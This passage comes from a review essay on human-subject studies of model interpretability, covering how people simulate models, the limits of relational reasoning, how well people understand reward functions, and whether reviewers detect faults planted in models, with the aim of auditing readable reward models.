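Across all the models combined, people took longer on both questions as the operation count rose. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for trees, but it showed no clear trend for logistic regression or neural networks. The study tested a narrower range of counts for those two models, which could have hidden a trend. Their counts also didn't overlap, so any difference between them could come from the number of operations or the kind of model.

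Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, and Slack and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. They didn't test trees or regressions of similar length, because those might have been too large to display, so the difficulty may come from neural networks rather than the number of operations. The figure also can't be converted into a number of reward features, because it includes lookups that a person would barely notice and counts a program's steps, which may differ from the ones people take.

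The study also tested no more than five inputs. The researchers had planned a dataset with ten, but dropped it to save time after some people in pilot studies took much longer than the expected 20 to 30 minutes. The researchers did not measure how accurate people would have been with ten inputs. Even in the main study, simulating a neural network sometimes took more than half an hour.

Participants spent much less time on the changed input than on the original, which suggests that they reused their earlier work. Reusing work is easy with a weighted sum, where a person recalculates one product and adjusts the total. In the network on the worksheet, each input feeds three sums, whose results feed three more, so changing one input can alter most of the numbers on the page. This may be why people did so badly.

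### Length, definitions and repetition in rules

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured which kinds of added complexity in if-then rules slow people down. The rules covered which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens. One example appears in a longer account of the experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). If an alien is calm, or is nodding while the weather is sunny, the rule recommends either spices or a combination of vegetables and grains.

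Participants used these rules for three tasks: choosing something that would suit the alien, checking whether a suggestion suited it, and saying whether that verdict would change if one fact about the alien changed. The first and third tasks correspond to simulation and the counterfactual task. The second is narrower than error detection because the rules determine which answers are correct.

The researchers ran three experiments on recipes and repeated them with medicines. One varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's outcome (2 or 5). Another varied the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5). The third varied how often the facts about the alien appeared in the rules (2 to 5 times). The table gives the estimated change in response time for each addition, among people who answered correctly.

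| Addition to the rules | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in the outcome | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the facts | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both the recipe and medicine experiments, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. For lines and terms, the text of Lage and colleagues' paper reports significant effects in the recipe experiments, but the p-values in its results table show them in the medicine experiments. For lines, p was below 0.0001 with medicines and 0.003 with recipes, and the significance threshold is about 0.0008 after correcting for the table's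 66 tests.

A new concept may seem to take more effort than a line partly because of the study's design. People needed every new concept to reach the answer, but they could skim the lines for the facts that applied to their alien. Similarly, a reviewer needs only a glance at a reward feature that is zero on the case under review, but has to include each active feature in the calculation.

None of these additions had a significant effect on accuracy. The number of outcome terms came closest. With medicines, each extra term lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 13%, but this effect was not significant after the correction (uncorrected p = 0.011). The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think people stayed accurate by taking longer. In pilot studies with time pressure, accuracy was much lower because people guessed rather than leave a question unanswered.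 Reviewers with a fixed number of hours might likewise make more mistakes on complicated rules, instead of taking longer as these participants did.

The type of question affected accuracy more than the form of the rules did. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were lower for the counterfactual question than for the simulation question: about a quarter as high with medicines and less than a fifth as high with recipes. Correct counterfactual answers also took 21 seconds longer with medicines and 14 seconds longer with recipes. The researchers suspect that people first worked out the original answer and then did the extra reasoning.

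Naming a repeated condition did not help people. They were faster when it was written out wherever it occurred, by 13 seconds for medicines and 8 for recipes, although the researchers had expected names to save time. This may be because a name makes the reader look in two places, or because the names carried no useful meaning. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, used "windy" to mean that an alien was checking the news or coughing. A name such as "politeness" helps a reader much more, so these results are weak evidence against meaningful names in a reward model.

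The accuracy figures also don't describe people in general, because only 367 of the 900 people recruited remained in the analysis. Most of the others had failed the practice questions. Professional reviewers may be more like the people who remained. The researchers also wrote only one set of rules for each combination of conditions, so a peculiarity of one ten-line set could be mistaken for an effect of length.

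### Tables, trees and larger models

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) had people solve problems with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions next to their outcomes, and with binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions are weighted combinations of several inputs. Tables were significantly better than the other formats for accuracy, speed and confidence, and participants also voted them the easiest to use.

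Lage and colleagues cite a less favourable result for tables, from a 1992 study by Subramanian and colleagues in which people working on games preferred trees. Preferring a format is different from performing well with it, so the two studies don't strictly conflict. But a designer can't assume one format is best for every subject and task.

Tables and trees also become too large to follow when many features each contribute a little. A complete table for four on/off features has 16 rows, and one for ten has 1,024. A weighted sum of 20 on/off features has only 20 weights, but a tree that reproduced it exactly could need more than a million endpoints. Any single path through that tree would still have only 20 comparisons. Trees and tables are practical when a few conditions determine the score in most cases, as in a rule that gives dangerous answers a very low score whatever else they contain.

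In some studies, people understood larger models better. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 qualitative study by Kulesza and colleagues that varied the completeness and accuracy of explanations of a recommendation system. More complete explanations helped people form accurate ideas of how the system worked. Allahyari and Lavesson found in 2011 that people sometimes rated larger models as easier to understand, perhaps because the smallest ones clashed with what they already knew. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* warns that treating comprehensibility as mere simplicity can produce models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible.

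These findings are compatible with the apartment experiments, in which people simulated a two-feature model better than an eight-feature one. An output is easier to calculate when the model has fewer features, but understanding a system may require the parts that a short description leaves out. In the earlier example, accuracy contributed 2.0 of answer A's score of 2.8, so a description that listed only politeness and length would be quick to read but would leave most of the score unexplained.

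None of these format comparisons tested whether people notice when a model is wrong. But in the study by Skirzynski and colleagues, people made more serious errors with weighted points than with logically equivalent rules. The easiest format to calculate with may therefore be a poor choice for catching mistakes.

### Memory limits and feature limits

Arguments for short models often appeal to the limits of working memory, which holds the information a person is using. George Miller's 1956 paper put its capacity at about seven items. In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued for about four when people can't rehearse or group the items. A group can itself count as one item. In an example from Lage and colleagues, CIAFBINSA is three items to someone who recognises the abbreviations CIA, FBI and NSA, and nine letters to someone who doesn't.

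Miller and Cowan estimated how much people can hold in their heads, but a reviewer can keep a reward model's weights on a screen and write down a running total. The reviewer needs to remember only the current step and can look back if they lose their place, so neither estimate is a limit on the number of features in the model.

The number of variables a person can consider together is a limit that matters more for auditing. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested this limit in *How many variables can humans process?*, using statistical interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Their 30 participants, academics and graduate students with experience of such data, had to match descriptions to bar charts on everyday topics, including people's taste in cakes. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, with a stronger preference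 for carrot cake than for chocolate. The interaction is three-way if this difference between carrot and chocolate also depends on whether the cakes have icing.

People's accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and they performed at chance on a five-way interaction. *How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) reports that a typical comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford and colleagues concluded that four interacting variables are at the limit of what people can process.

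Keeping the information in view doesn't remove the difficulty. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave a version of the cake task to 86 students and left the charts and descriptions on the screen until they answered. Each student got two problems with one four-way interaction and two with a pair of separate three-way interactions, with a similar amount of text and number of bars. 63 students got both of the paired three-way problems right, and 50 got both of the four-way problems right. Students took an average of 52 seconds on the paired three-way problems and 65 seconds on the four-way problems. Since the amount of material was about equal, the extra difficulty probably came from having to relate more variables at once.

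The same data show that people can sometimes follow four-way interactions. Each problem had four possible answers, so if all 86 students had guessed, only about five would have got both four-way problems right. The students had already seen worked examples and done practice problems with feedback. Researchers still disagree about what limits working memory. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* lists rival accounts in which the limit is set by the number of objects, their features or the relations among them.

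*Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) explains why a long task can still be manageable. In their theory, mental load depends on the hardest single step, not on the total amount of work. People can lower the load by splitting a task into steps or by combining several variables into one. For example, speed relates distance and time, but a driver can read it as one number on a dial. The driver can check the current speed this way, but can't work out from the dial alone how the speed would change if the same trip took longer.

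A reviewer can easily split a linear reward into steps, multiplying each feature's value by its weight and adding the product to a running total. Each multiplication or addition involves only three numbers, the two being combined and the result, so on this theory the two-hundredth feature is no harder to process than the second.

Long sums still take time and give people more chances to make mistakes. In the sparse-autoencoder model of Zhang and colleagues, up to 192 features can be active on one answer. If a reviewer had, for illustration, an independent 1% chance of making a mistake on each feature, they would get through 8 features without a mistake about 92% of the time, but through 192 only about 15% of the time. Software can do the arithmetic without mistakes, but the reviewer must still check that each feature is present in the text.

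### Why interactions cost more

Splitting the work into steps is less helpful when features interact. A reward with pairwise interactions adds a term for each pair of features:

$$R = \sum_{i} w_i\phi_i + \sum_{i<j} v_{ij}\,\phi_i\phi_j$$

The new number vᵢⱼ is the weight on the product of features i and j. With n features, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of features.

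| Features | Possible pairs | Possible groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 192 | 18,336 | 1,161,280 |

If a model has a weight for each feature and each pair of features, a reviewer would have to read 36 weights for 8 features and 210 for 20. Most of the pair weights might be zero, but the reviewer would need a reason to believe that, such as a design that allows only a few named interactions.

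The extra reading is only part of the cost. In a purely additive reward, one more unit of feature i changes the score by wᵢ, whatever the rest of the answer looks like. With pairwise interactions, the change is

$$w_i + \sum_{j \neq i} v_{ij}\,\phi_j$$

which depends on the value of every feature that interacts with i. The question "what does length do to the reward?" no longer has a single answer.

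Suppose the designers in the earlier example want length to count only to the extent that an answer is accurate. They replace the term 0.3 × length with 0.3 × length × accuracy and leave the other weights unchanged. Answer A still scores 2.8. Answer B, with 300 words and half its claims correct, now earns 0.45 for length instead of 0.9, so its total falls from 3.2 to 2.75, slightly below A's.

The change also stops padding from raising the score of an answer whose claims are all false. No single weight on length could do this and still reward length in accurate answers. Banning interactions to keep a model readable can therefore rule out the reward its designers want.

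The counterfactual task becomes harder because the effect of length now depends on accuracy. An extra hundred words adds 0.3 to the score of a fully accurate answer, 0.15 to that of answer B and nothing to that of a completely false one. The effect of accuracy is also harder to summarise, because it is larger in long answers than in short ones. A reviewer who tests length only on accurate answers would overestimate its effect on less accurate ones.

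People in the study by Slack and colleagues ran decision trees more accurately than weighted sums, even though trees are full of interactions, since each comparison matters only if the earlier ones led to it. This is probably because a tree lets people deal with the conditions for a given case one at a time. A reviewer could likewise check that an answer is accurate, that the user asked for detail and that the topic isn't urgent before giving credit for length. Describing how those three conditions and length jointly affect the reward across all answers is more like the cake problems, and four interacting features already reach the limit that Halford and colleagues found.

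A designer can make an interaction look additive by giving the product of two features its own name. The product of accuracy and length, for example, could appear in the list as "accurate length" with a weight of 0.3, and the reviewer could add it up like any other feature. But to say what happens when an answer gets longer, the reviewer would have to unpack the name. Interactions can be even harder to find inside a complex learned feature, such as a network's score for "helpfulness". The list of weights would still look additive, and the reviewer would find the interactions only by testing how the feature responds to different answers.

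## Experiments on understanding reward functions

Participants in the apartment and worksheet experiments had to work out a price or a yes-or-no answer. Researchers who study reward functions also test whether people can predict the behaviour that a reward produces. Most of these experiments use robots, games and small grid worlds, where a computer can find the best possible behaviour and compare people's answers with it.

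### Two kinds of understanding

*Transparent Value Alignment*, a doctoral thesis (Sanneman, 2023), tested four measures of how well a person's idea of an agent's reward matches the real one. A factor analysis, which looks for measures that rise and fall together, found two components. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's. Policy alignment is how similar the resulting policies are, where a policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation.

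Sanneman and colleagues give a formula for one measure of each kind. For feature ranking, a person puts the features in order of importance. The researchers break that order into pairs, such as "accuracy outweighs length", and compare them with the pairs from the true weights:

$$\text{FR} = \frac{|W_H \cap W_{GT}|}{|W_H \cup W_{GT}|}$$

W_H is the set of pairs from the person's order and W_GT is the set from the true order. The score is the number of pairs that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a reversed one.

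In the chatbot example, the true order is accuracy, agreement, politeness, length, which gives six ordered pairs. Someone who swaps agreement and politeness gets five of them right. The two orders contain seven different pairs between them, so the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. Random orders of four features would average about 0.37.

For best demonstration, the person shows what they think is the best way to do a task, such as a route across a grid. The researchers score it with the true reward:

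$$\text{BD} = 1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^-)}$$

Here ξ* is the best possible demonstration, ξᴴ is the person's and ξ⁻ is the worst possible. The numerator is the regret, the reward lost by not giving the best demonstration. Dividing by the gap in reward between the best and worst demonstrations puts the score between 0 and 1.

A person can do well on feature ranking and still choose badly, because a ranking doesn't show how much larger one weight is than another. Suppose a reviewer has to pick the answer with the highest reward from a set of four. Two are answers A and B from the earlier example, with rewards of 2.8 and 3.2. The third is polite, agrees with the user, runs to 700 words and gets every fact wrong, and its reward is 3.4. The fourth is short, rude, disagrees with the user and also gets every fact wrong, and its reward is 0.3. A reviewer who has ranked the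 features perfectly might pick A because accuracy has the largest weight. That reviewer scores 1 on feature ranking and 1 − 0.6/3.1, or about 0.81, on best demonstration.

Even 0.81 overstates the reviewer's performance, because the reviewer missed that the highest-scoring answer is entirely false. The worst answer is so bad that any reasonable choice looks close to the best one.

Conversely, a person can choose the best demonstration without knowing how the reward weights its features. If one route across a field is both the shortest and the driest, they would get full marks for choosing it even if they were wrong about whether the reward puts more weight on distance or on mud.

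The measures have also given different results in practice. When Sanneman and colleagues tested simplified explanations of a reward based on colours, less accurate explanations were associated with worse feature ranking, but accuracy had no significant correlation with performance on best demonstration.

Feature ranking would be easy to use on a readable reward model for a chatbot. Best demonstration would be harder to use, because nobody can find the best and worst of all possible answers. Developers could only score a reviewer's choice against a sample of answers.

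### Adding features to a reward

The most direct test of how the number of features affects people's understanding of a reward function is Sanneman and Shah's *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). It compared several ways of explaining reward functions of different sizes. Their plan, published a year earlier, included showing the full reward, showing only some of its features, grouping features into abstractions, and showing examples or summaries of the agent's behaviour.

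People had a higher workload and understood the reward less well when it had more features. Showing them the reward directly was still effective at every size tested. These findings are compatible because the first compares large rewards with small ones, while the second compares explanations of the same reward. Leaving features out of an explanation doesn't remove them from the reward.

Workload was also higher when participants saw all or nearly all of the reward, so leaving out only a few features may not save much effort. Abstractions helped participants understand the reward better than any other approach except direct information. For the larger rewards, participants shown abstractions also had lower workload and gave better ratings.

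The abstracts of the paper and of Sanneman's thesis, which covers the wider series of experiments, give neither feature counts nor sample sizes. They show the direction of the effect, but not its size or how many features make a list too long. "High complexity" in such an experiment could easily mean fewer features than a sparse-autoencoder reward model activates on one answer.

The thesis experiments also varied how many tasks people performed while receiving the explanation, and how many agents shared the work. Across the series, Sanneman found a trade-off between giving people complete information and limiting their workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if they suited the subject and the person using them.

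People rated scenarios with more agents more positively. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few agents with complicated ones. The ratings don't show whether people would catch more errors in several small reward models than in one large one, because they didn't measure error detection.

### From weights to behaviour

Experts should have little trouble with a two-feature reward if long lists are the main obstacle. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning, the method of training a system with rewards. The test used a game on a four-by-four grid with food and water in the corners. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its goal is to be not hungry for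 as many of 200 steps as possible. The reward is a weighted sum of two on/off features, hunger and thirst.

Participants first watched clips of 12 runs of the game, which they understood a domain expert had ranked from best to worst. They then repeatedly chose which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences. A choice counted as a success if agents trained on the chosen reward function performed better than agents trained on the other. The researchers trained agents with three learning algorithms and many settings, so a lucky training run was unlikely to decide the result.

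Each participant worked under three conditions. In one, they saw only the two reward functions, with the ranked clips still available. In another, they also saw a score for how well each function agreed with the expert's ranking. The last condition added a chart comparing the rankings. The score, called the trajectory alignment coefficient, is

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

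P is the number of pairs of runs that the reward and the expert rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the expert. Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q)/(P + Q), which is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Its reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings differ on one of six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

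| Information shown | Successful choices | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and alignment score | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, alignment score and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

With only the reward functions, six of the 11 participants chose no better than random. One participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Six participants spent more time on the unaided choices and still did worse on them. But three participants chose perfectly without the score.

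The participants had only two features to consider and could surely see which weight was larger, so the difficulty must have come from working out how an agent would behave over 200 steps. For example, a reward can give its highest score to being fed and not thirsty, as the expert would want, and still teach the agent to stay beside the water. This happens if avoiding thirst earns so much more reward than eating that the trip to the food isn't worthwhile.

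The improvement with the alignment score is less surprising than it looks, because the "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success, which made the score close to an answer key. A real expert would need time to rank the runs and might rank some wrongly. The researchers also picked reward functions that differed in scale or gave misleading impressions of which states were good, which probably made the unaided task harder than usual.

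Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up with more weights, described in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent lands a spacecraft between two flags. All 11 saw 15 pairs of clips, the expert's choice in each pair, and the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the alignment score.

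Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it (p = 0.042). The group with the score also reported 30% lower workload (p = 0.02). Results varied widely between individuals. The standard error for the group without the score was 20 percentage points, which would result if one of five people designed an almost perfect reward and the other four failed almost completely.

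People without the score could have got most of the same information by counting how many of the 15 pairs their weights put in the right order. The score may still be useful because it shows immediately whether a change of weights was an improvement. Even with the score, people adjusted the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 times without it.

The two experiments can't show whether eight features are harder than two, because one asked people to choose a reward and the other asked them to write one. A developer could calculate the same score for a chatbot from answers that people have already ranked. But a few dozen ranked answers would cover very little of what a chatbot might write, whereas an agent in a small grid world can do only a limited number of things.

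### Watching an agent at work

Reviewers can also learn about a reward by watching a trained agent. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), 124 people with no training in AI watched an agent play a simple war game. The agent controlled a tank and, at each of 14 decision points, chose one of four targets to attack. Participants predicted each choice before the agent made it, then saw its move and, in three of the four groups, an explanation.

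The agent predicted its future reward from each target as a sum of six components:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c=1}^{6} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here s is the current state of the game, a is a possible attack, and each Q_c is the predicted future reward of one type, such as damage to enemy forts or the destruction of friendly ones. The agent attacked the target with the largest total. One group saw these predictions as 24 bars. Another saw saliency maps, which use brightness to mark the objects that most affected the agent's predictions. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

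At the end, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers scored the descriptions mainly on four ideas: the agent behaves consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none (p = 0.005).

The bars probably accounted for much of the benefit. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars gave better descriptions than people who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the corresponding difference for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). But people who saw bars reported higher mental demand than those who saw only maps, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.007).

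During training, the agent had sometimes attacked at random and hit its own side. It also had a real flaw, because its predictions still allowed for these accidents after the random attacks had stopped. The bars therefore showed large expected losses from harming friendly units, even when the agent was about to attack an enemy. Only eight participants described this flaw, and all eight had seen the bars. If the bars made no difference, the chance of that would be less than 1 in 200.

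The breakdown helped people find a fault, but only about one in eight people who saw the breakdown mentioned the fault. Others may have noticed it without writing it down, since the question was about how the agent worked, not its faults.

Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with none was the most accurate. In one of these cases, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with no explanation gave that reason, while one who had seen both explanations tried to combine several factors and chose the wrong target.

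Three decision points are weak evidence of harm, because each of four equally good groups would come last at three or four of the 14 by chance. Anderson and colleagues also support the idea of overload with evidence that people who saw both explanations felt more time pressure than the separate effects of bars and maps would predict (p = 0.015), and that some complained of confusion. But this group could see up to four rows of maps where the maps-only group saw one, so the additional maps may have caused the extra burden, rather than the combination of bars and maps.

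The bars were most useful when the agent's behaviour went against common sense. It ignored enemy tanks unless nothing else was left to attack, and at one point 77% of participants wrongly predicted its choice. About two-thirds of the 19 who got it right had seen the bars, which showed them that destroying a fort earned more than destroying a tank, even one that was threatening a friendly city.

People who saw only the bars also referred to the current state of the game less often than people in the other groups (p = 0.0007). Many instead tried to predict how the next bars would look. This resembles the apartment experiments, in which people who saw the weights were less likely to correct the price of an oddly designed apartment. Anderson and colleagues suspect that people spent too long looking at the bars, which were on a different part of the screen from the game, but they didn't track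 eye movements.

Every breakdown in the study had six components, so it provides little evidence about how many features a person can audit. Its bars also showed predicted rewards over the rest of the game, whereas the table for answers A and B shows what each feature adds to the score of a finished answer. The second kind should be easier to read because it involves no forecast, but it could still draw a reviewer's attention away from the answer itself.

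### A few features at a time

A designer who has to balance many features can sometimes divide the work so that only a few matter at once. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) showed people the path a robot should take in each of several environments. People then set the feature weights with sliders until the robot followed that path. In the joint version, they had to find one set of weights that worked in every environment, while in the independent version they set separate weights for each environment and software combined them.

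The software treats each set of weights as a clue to the true reward. Suppose the designer chose weights w̃ᵢ for environment i, and these weights lead the robot along path ξᵢ. For any candidate set of true weights w, the software calculates

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}_1, \dots, \tilde{w}_N) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_i;\, w)}}{Z_i(w)}$$

P(w) is how plausible the candidate was at the start, and β is the designer's assumed reliability. Zᵢ(w) sums the same exponential over the alternative weights the designer could have chosen, which turns each fraction into a probability. A candidate becomes more plausible if the designer's paths earn a high reward under it compared with the paths that other weights would have produced. The robot then plans with the average of the candidates, weighted by plausibility. The separate weights don't have to agree, as long as each leads to good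 behaviour in its own environment.

Thirty people from Mechanical Turk tried both versions on a grid with five environments, and 60 tried both on a simulated robot arm with four features: the distances to a person's head, their torso, a vase and a table. Across the two experiments, the independent version took 51% less time on average and led to 70% less regret in new environments. People also found it easier, and on the grid its average rating for ease and speed was 5.49, compared with 2.35 for the other version.

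Some of the improvement could have come from the software's calculation rather than from splitting the work. Ratner and colleagues checked this by applying a similar calculation to the jointly designed weights. The calculation improved those weights, but independent design still had significantly lower regret.

In a further experiment with 80 people, the researchers varied how many of the grid's five terrain features appeared in each environment. Working on one environment at a time helped when three or four features were present, but made little difference with two or five. Two features were easy to trade off either way, and when all five were present, designers still had to balance all of them in every environment.

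The result for ease of use was the most robust, and it held up after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The improvements in time and regret at three and four features appeared only in the comparisons the researchers had planned. The range of feature counts was also narrow, so the finding is better evidence for the general pattern than for three or four in particular.

The independent version led to lower regret and better ratings with three, five, seven or nine environments, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five. It requires designing a separate reward for each environment, so as the number of environments grows, the extra work eventually uses up the time saved.

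In the chatbot setting, the number of terrains present corresponds to the number of active features. A developer could sort test prompts into groups, such as arithmetic questions and requests for sympathy, and have reviewers consider only the features active in each group. The experiment gives some reason to expect this to help, as long as each group activates only some of the features. However, the participants were writing a reward rather than checking one, and they could see the correct path, which has no equivalent for a chatbot.

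Another way to narrow the task is to tell people which features to think about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) note that someone showing a robot how to carry a cup may concentrate on keeping it upright and forget to keep it away from a laptop. The demonstrations then look the same as those of a person who doesn't care about the laptop. The paper's software looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names them and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after hearing which features were in doubt than after getting no guidance or watching the robot.

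Comparisons between chatbot answers are ambiguous in the same way. If reviewers' choices show no consistent preference about length, the reviewers may not care about length or may not have noticed it.

In a study of 12 people who answered a robot's questions about their preferences, *Asking Smarter Questions* found that explaining which features a question concerned significantly reduced perceived workload (p = 0.002). But participants' overall rankings of the methods did not differ significantly, and their comments suggested that focusing on a few features could conflict with wanting to balance several goals at once.

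## Whether reviewers find faults in models they can read

In most of the reward experiments so far, people predicted, described or wrote a reward, but an auditor has to discover that something is wrong with one. Researchers study this with planted faults, known errors they put into a model before people review it.

A reviewer can notice a bad output without finding its cause. In the apartment experiments, a warning about the odd layouts helped people correct the model's price estimates, but auditors often get no such warning, because they have to look for faults that nobody suspects.

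None of the studies below tested whether people catch more faults with fewer features. Some varied the warnings, questions, explanations and tools that people received, and others observed how people worked.

### Wrong outputs and wrong reasons

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-recognition software. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the breeds the model predicted, and heat maps marking the parts of each picture that most affected the prediction. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One model had no planted fault, and the others had faults of four kinds.

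Testers gave the sound model median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with three kinds of heat map. They gave a model trained on partly mislabelled pictures 1, 2 and 1. They also rejected a model whose top layer the researchers had reset and one that had to classify breeds it had never seen. In all three cases, they relied mainly on the wrong breed names and paid little attention to the heat maps.

The remaining faulty model had learned to use the background of the picture. Testers gave it median ratings of 2, 2 and 3, and some still recommended it. Yet most testers said the heat map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. They had seen evidence of the cause, but it didn't lead them to reject the model as firmly as wrong breed names did.

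Adebayo and colleagues point out that testers may have relied on the breed names because they already knew something about dogs. A reviewer of a reward model often has less knowledge to rely on, because a reward of 3.2 doesn't look wrong by itself the way a beagle labelled as a pug does. Many reward faults may therefore be more like the background fault, where the output isn't obviously wrong and the reviewer has to act on a suspicious reason alone.

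Someone can give a model a 2 without knowing what is wrong with it, so these ratings don't measure how often people find faults. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes stricter tests. In one, people suggest changes to the model's features or correct its explanations, and the researchers measure how much the model improves. In another, the researchers corrupt a known share of the training examples and count how many of them people find. The first test measures whether people can make a useful repair, which is closer to debugging than a rating is.

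### Faults that nobody mentioned

A later experiment, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), compared people who knew what kind of fault to look for with people who didn't. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned only one group about possible spurious signals, which are details that predict the answer in the training data but have no real connection to it.

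The researchers planted three signals: a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they added it to pictures that the model had placed in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for picture x, c is the signal, and j is the class paired with that signal in training. A model counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. The same check would work for a reward model. An auditor could add a suspect property to many answers and count how often the preferred answer changes.

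Participants saw only the model's predictions or one of three types of explanation: heat maps, scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, or the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median recommendation on the same five-point scale.

| Display | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
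|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The only group that clearly rejected the faulty model was the one that received a warning and saw concept scores. People who received the warning but saw only predictions still gave the faulty model a 4.

The medians also give some reason to doubt the one success. People with concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one with or without a warning, and the warning lowered both ratings by a point. The warning may have made people more suspicious of every model without making them better at telling a faulty one from a sound one. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, but the possibility is a reason to include sound models as well as faulty ones when testing reviewers.

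The explanations were also flawed. For the dog-breed models, Adebayo and colleagues compared each heat map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Depending on the heat-map method, the average similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that ignored it. A bright patch over the tag was therefore poor evidence that the model used it. For the blurred background, the heat maps of faulty models had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets, so people would have had trouble seeing that fault even if they knew about it.

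Concept scores gave fewer false alarms, but someone has to choose the concepts first. If nobody thought to test the tag, the scores for other concepts did not reveal the problem. The researchers also tried software that cuts pictures into segments and treats the segments as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

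Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well explanation methods detect spurious signals that nobody specified in advance, and argues that some may be effective. But an explanation that contains evidence of such a signal helps only if a reviewer notices it, as the background fault showed.

A readable reward model avoids part of this problem, because every feature that affects the score is on the list. A reviewer can see that agreement with the user has a weight of 0.8 without having thought to look for it. But this only works if the feature names are accurate. A reward for mentioning goblins could be hidden inside a learned feature called "helpfulness".

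### Data scientists and readable models

People who build models for a living might be expected to do better. In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six of them worked with a generalised additive model, which has the form

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} f_i(x_i)$$

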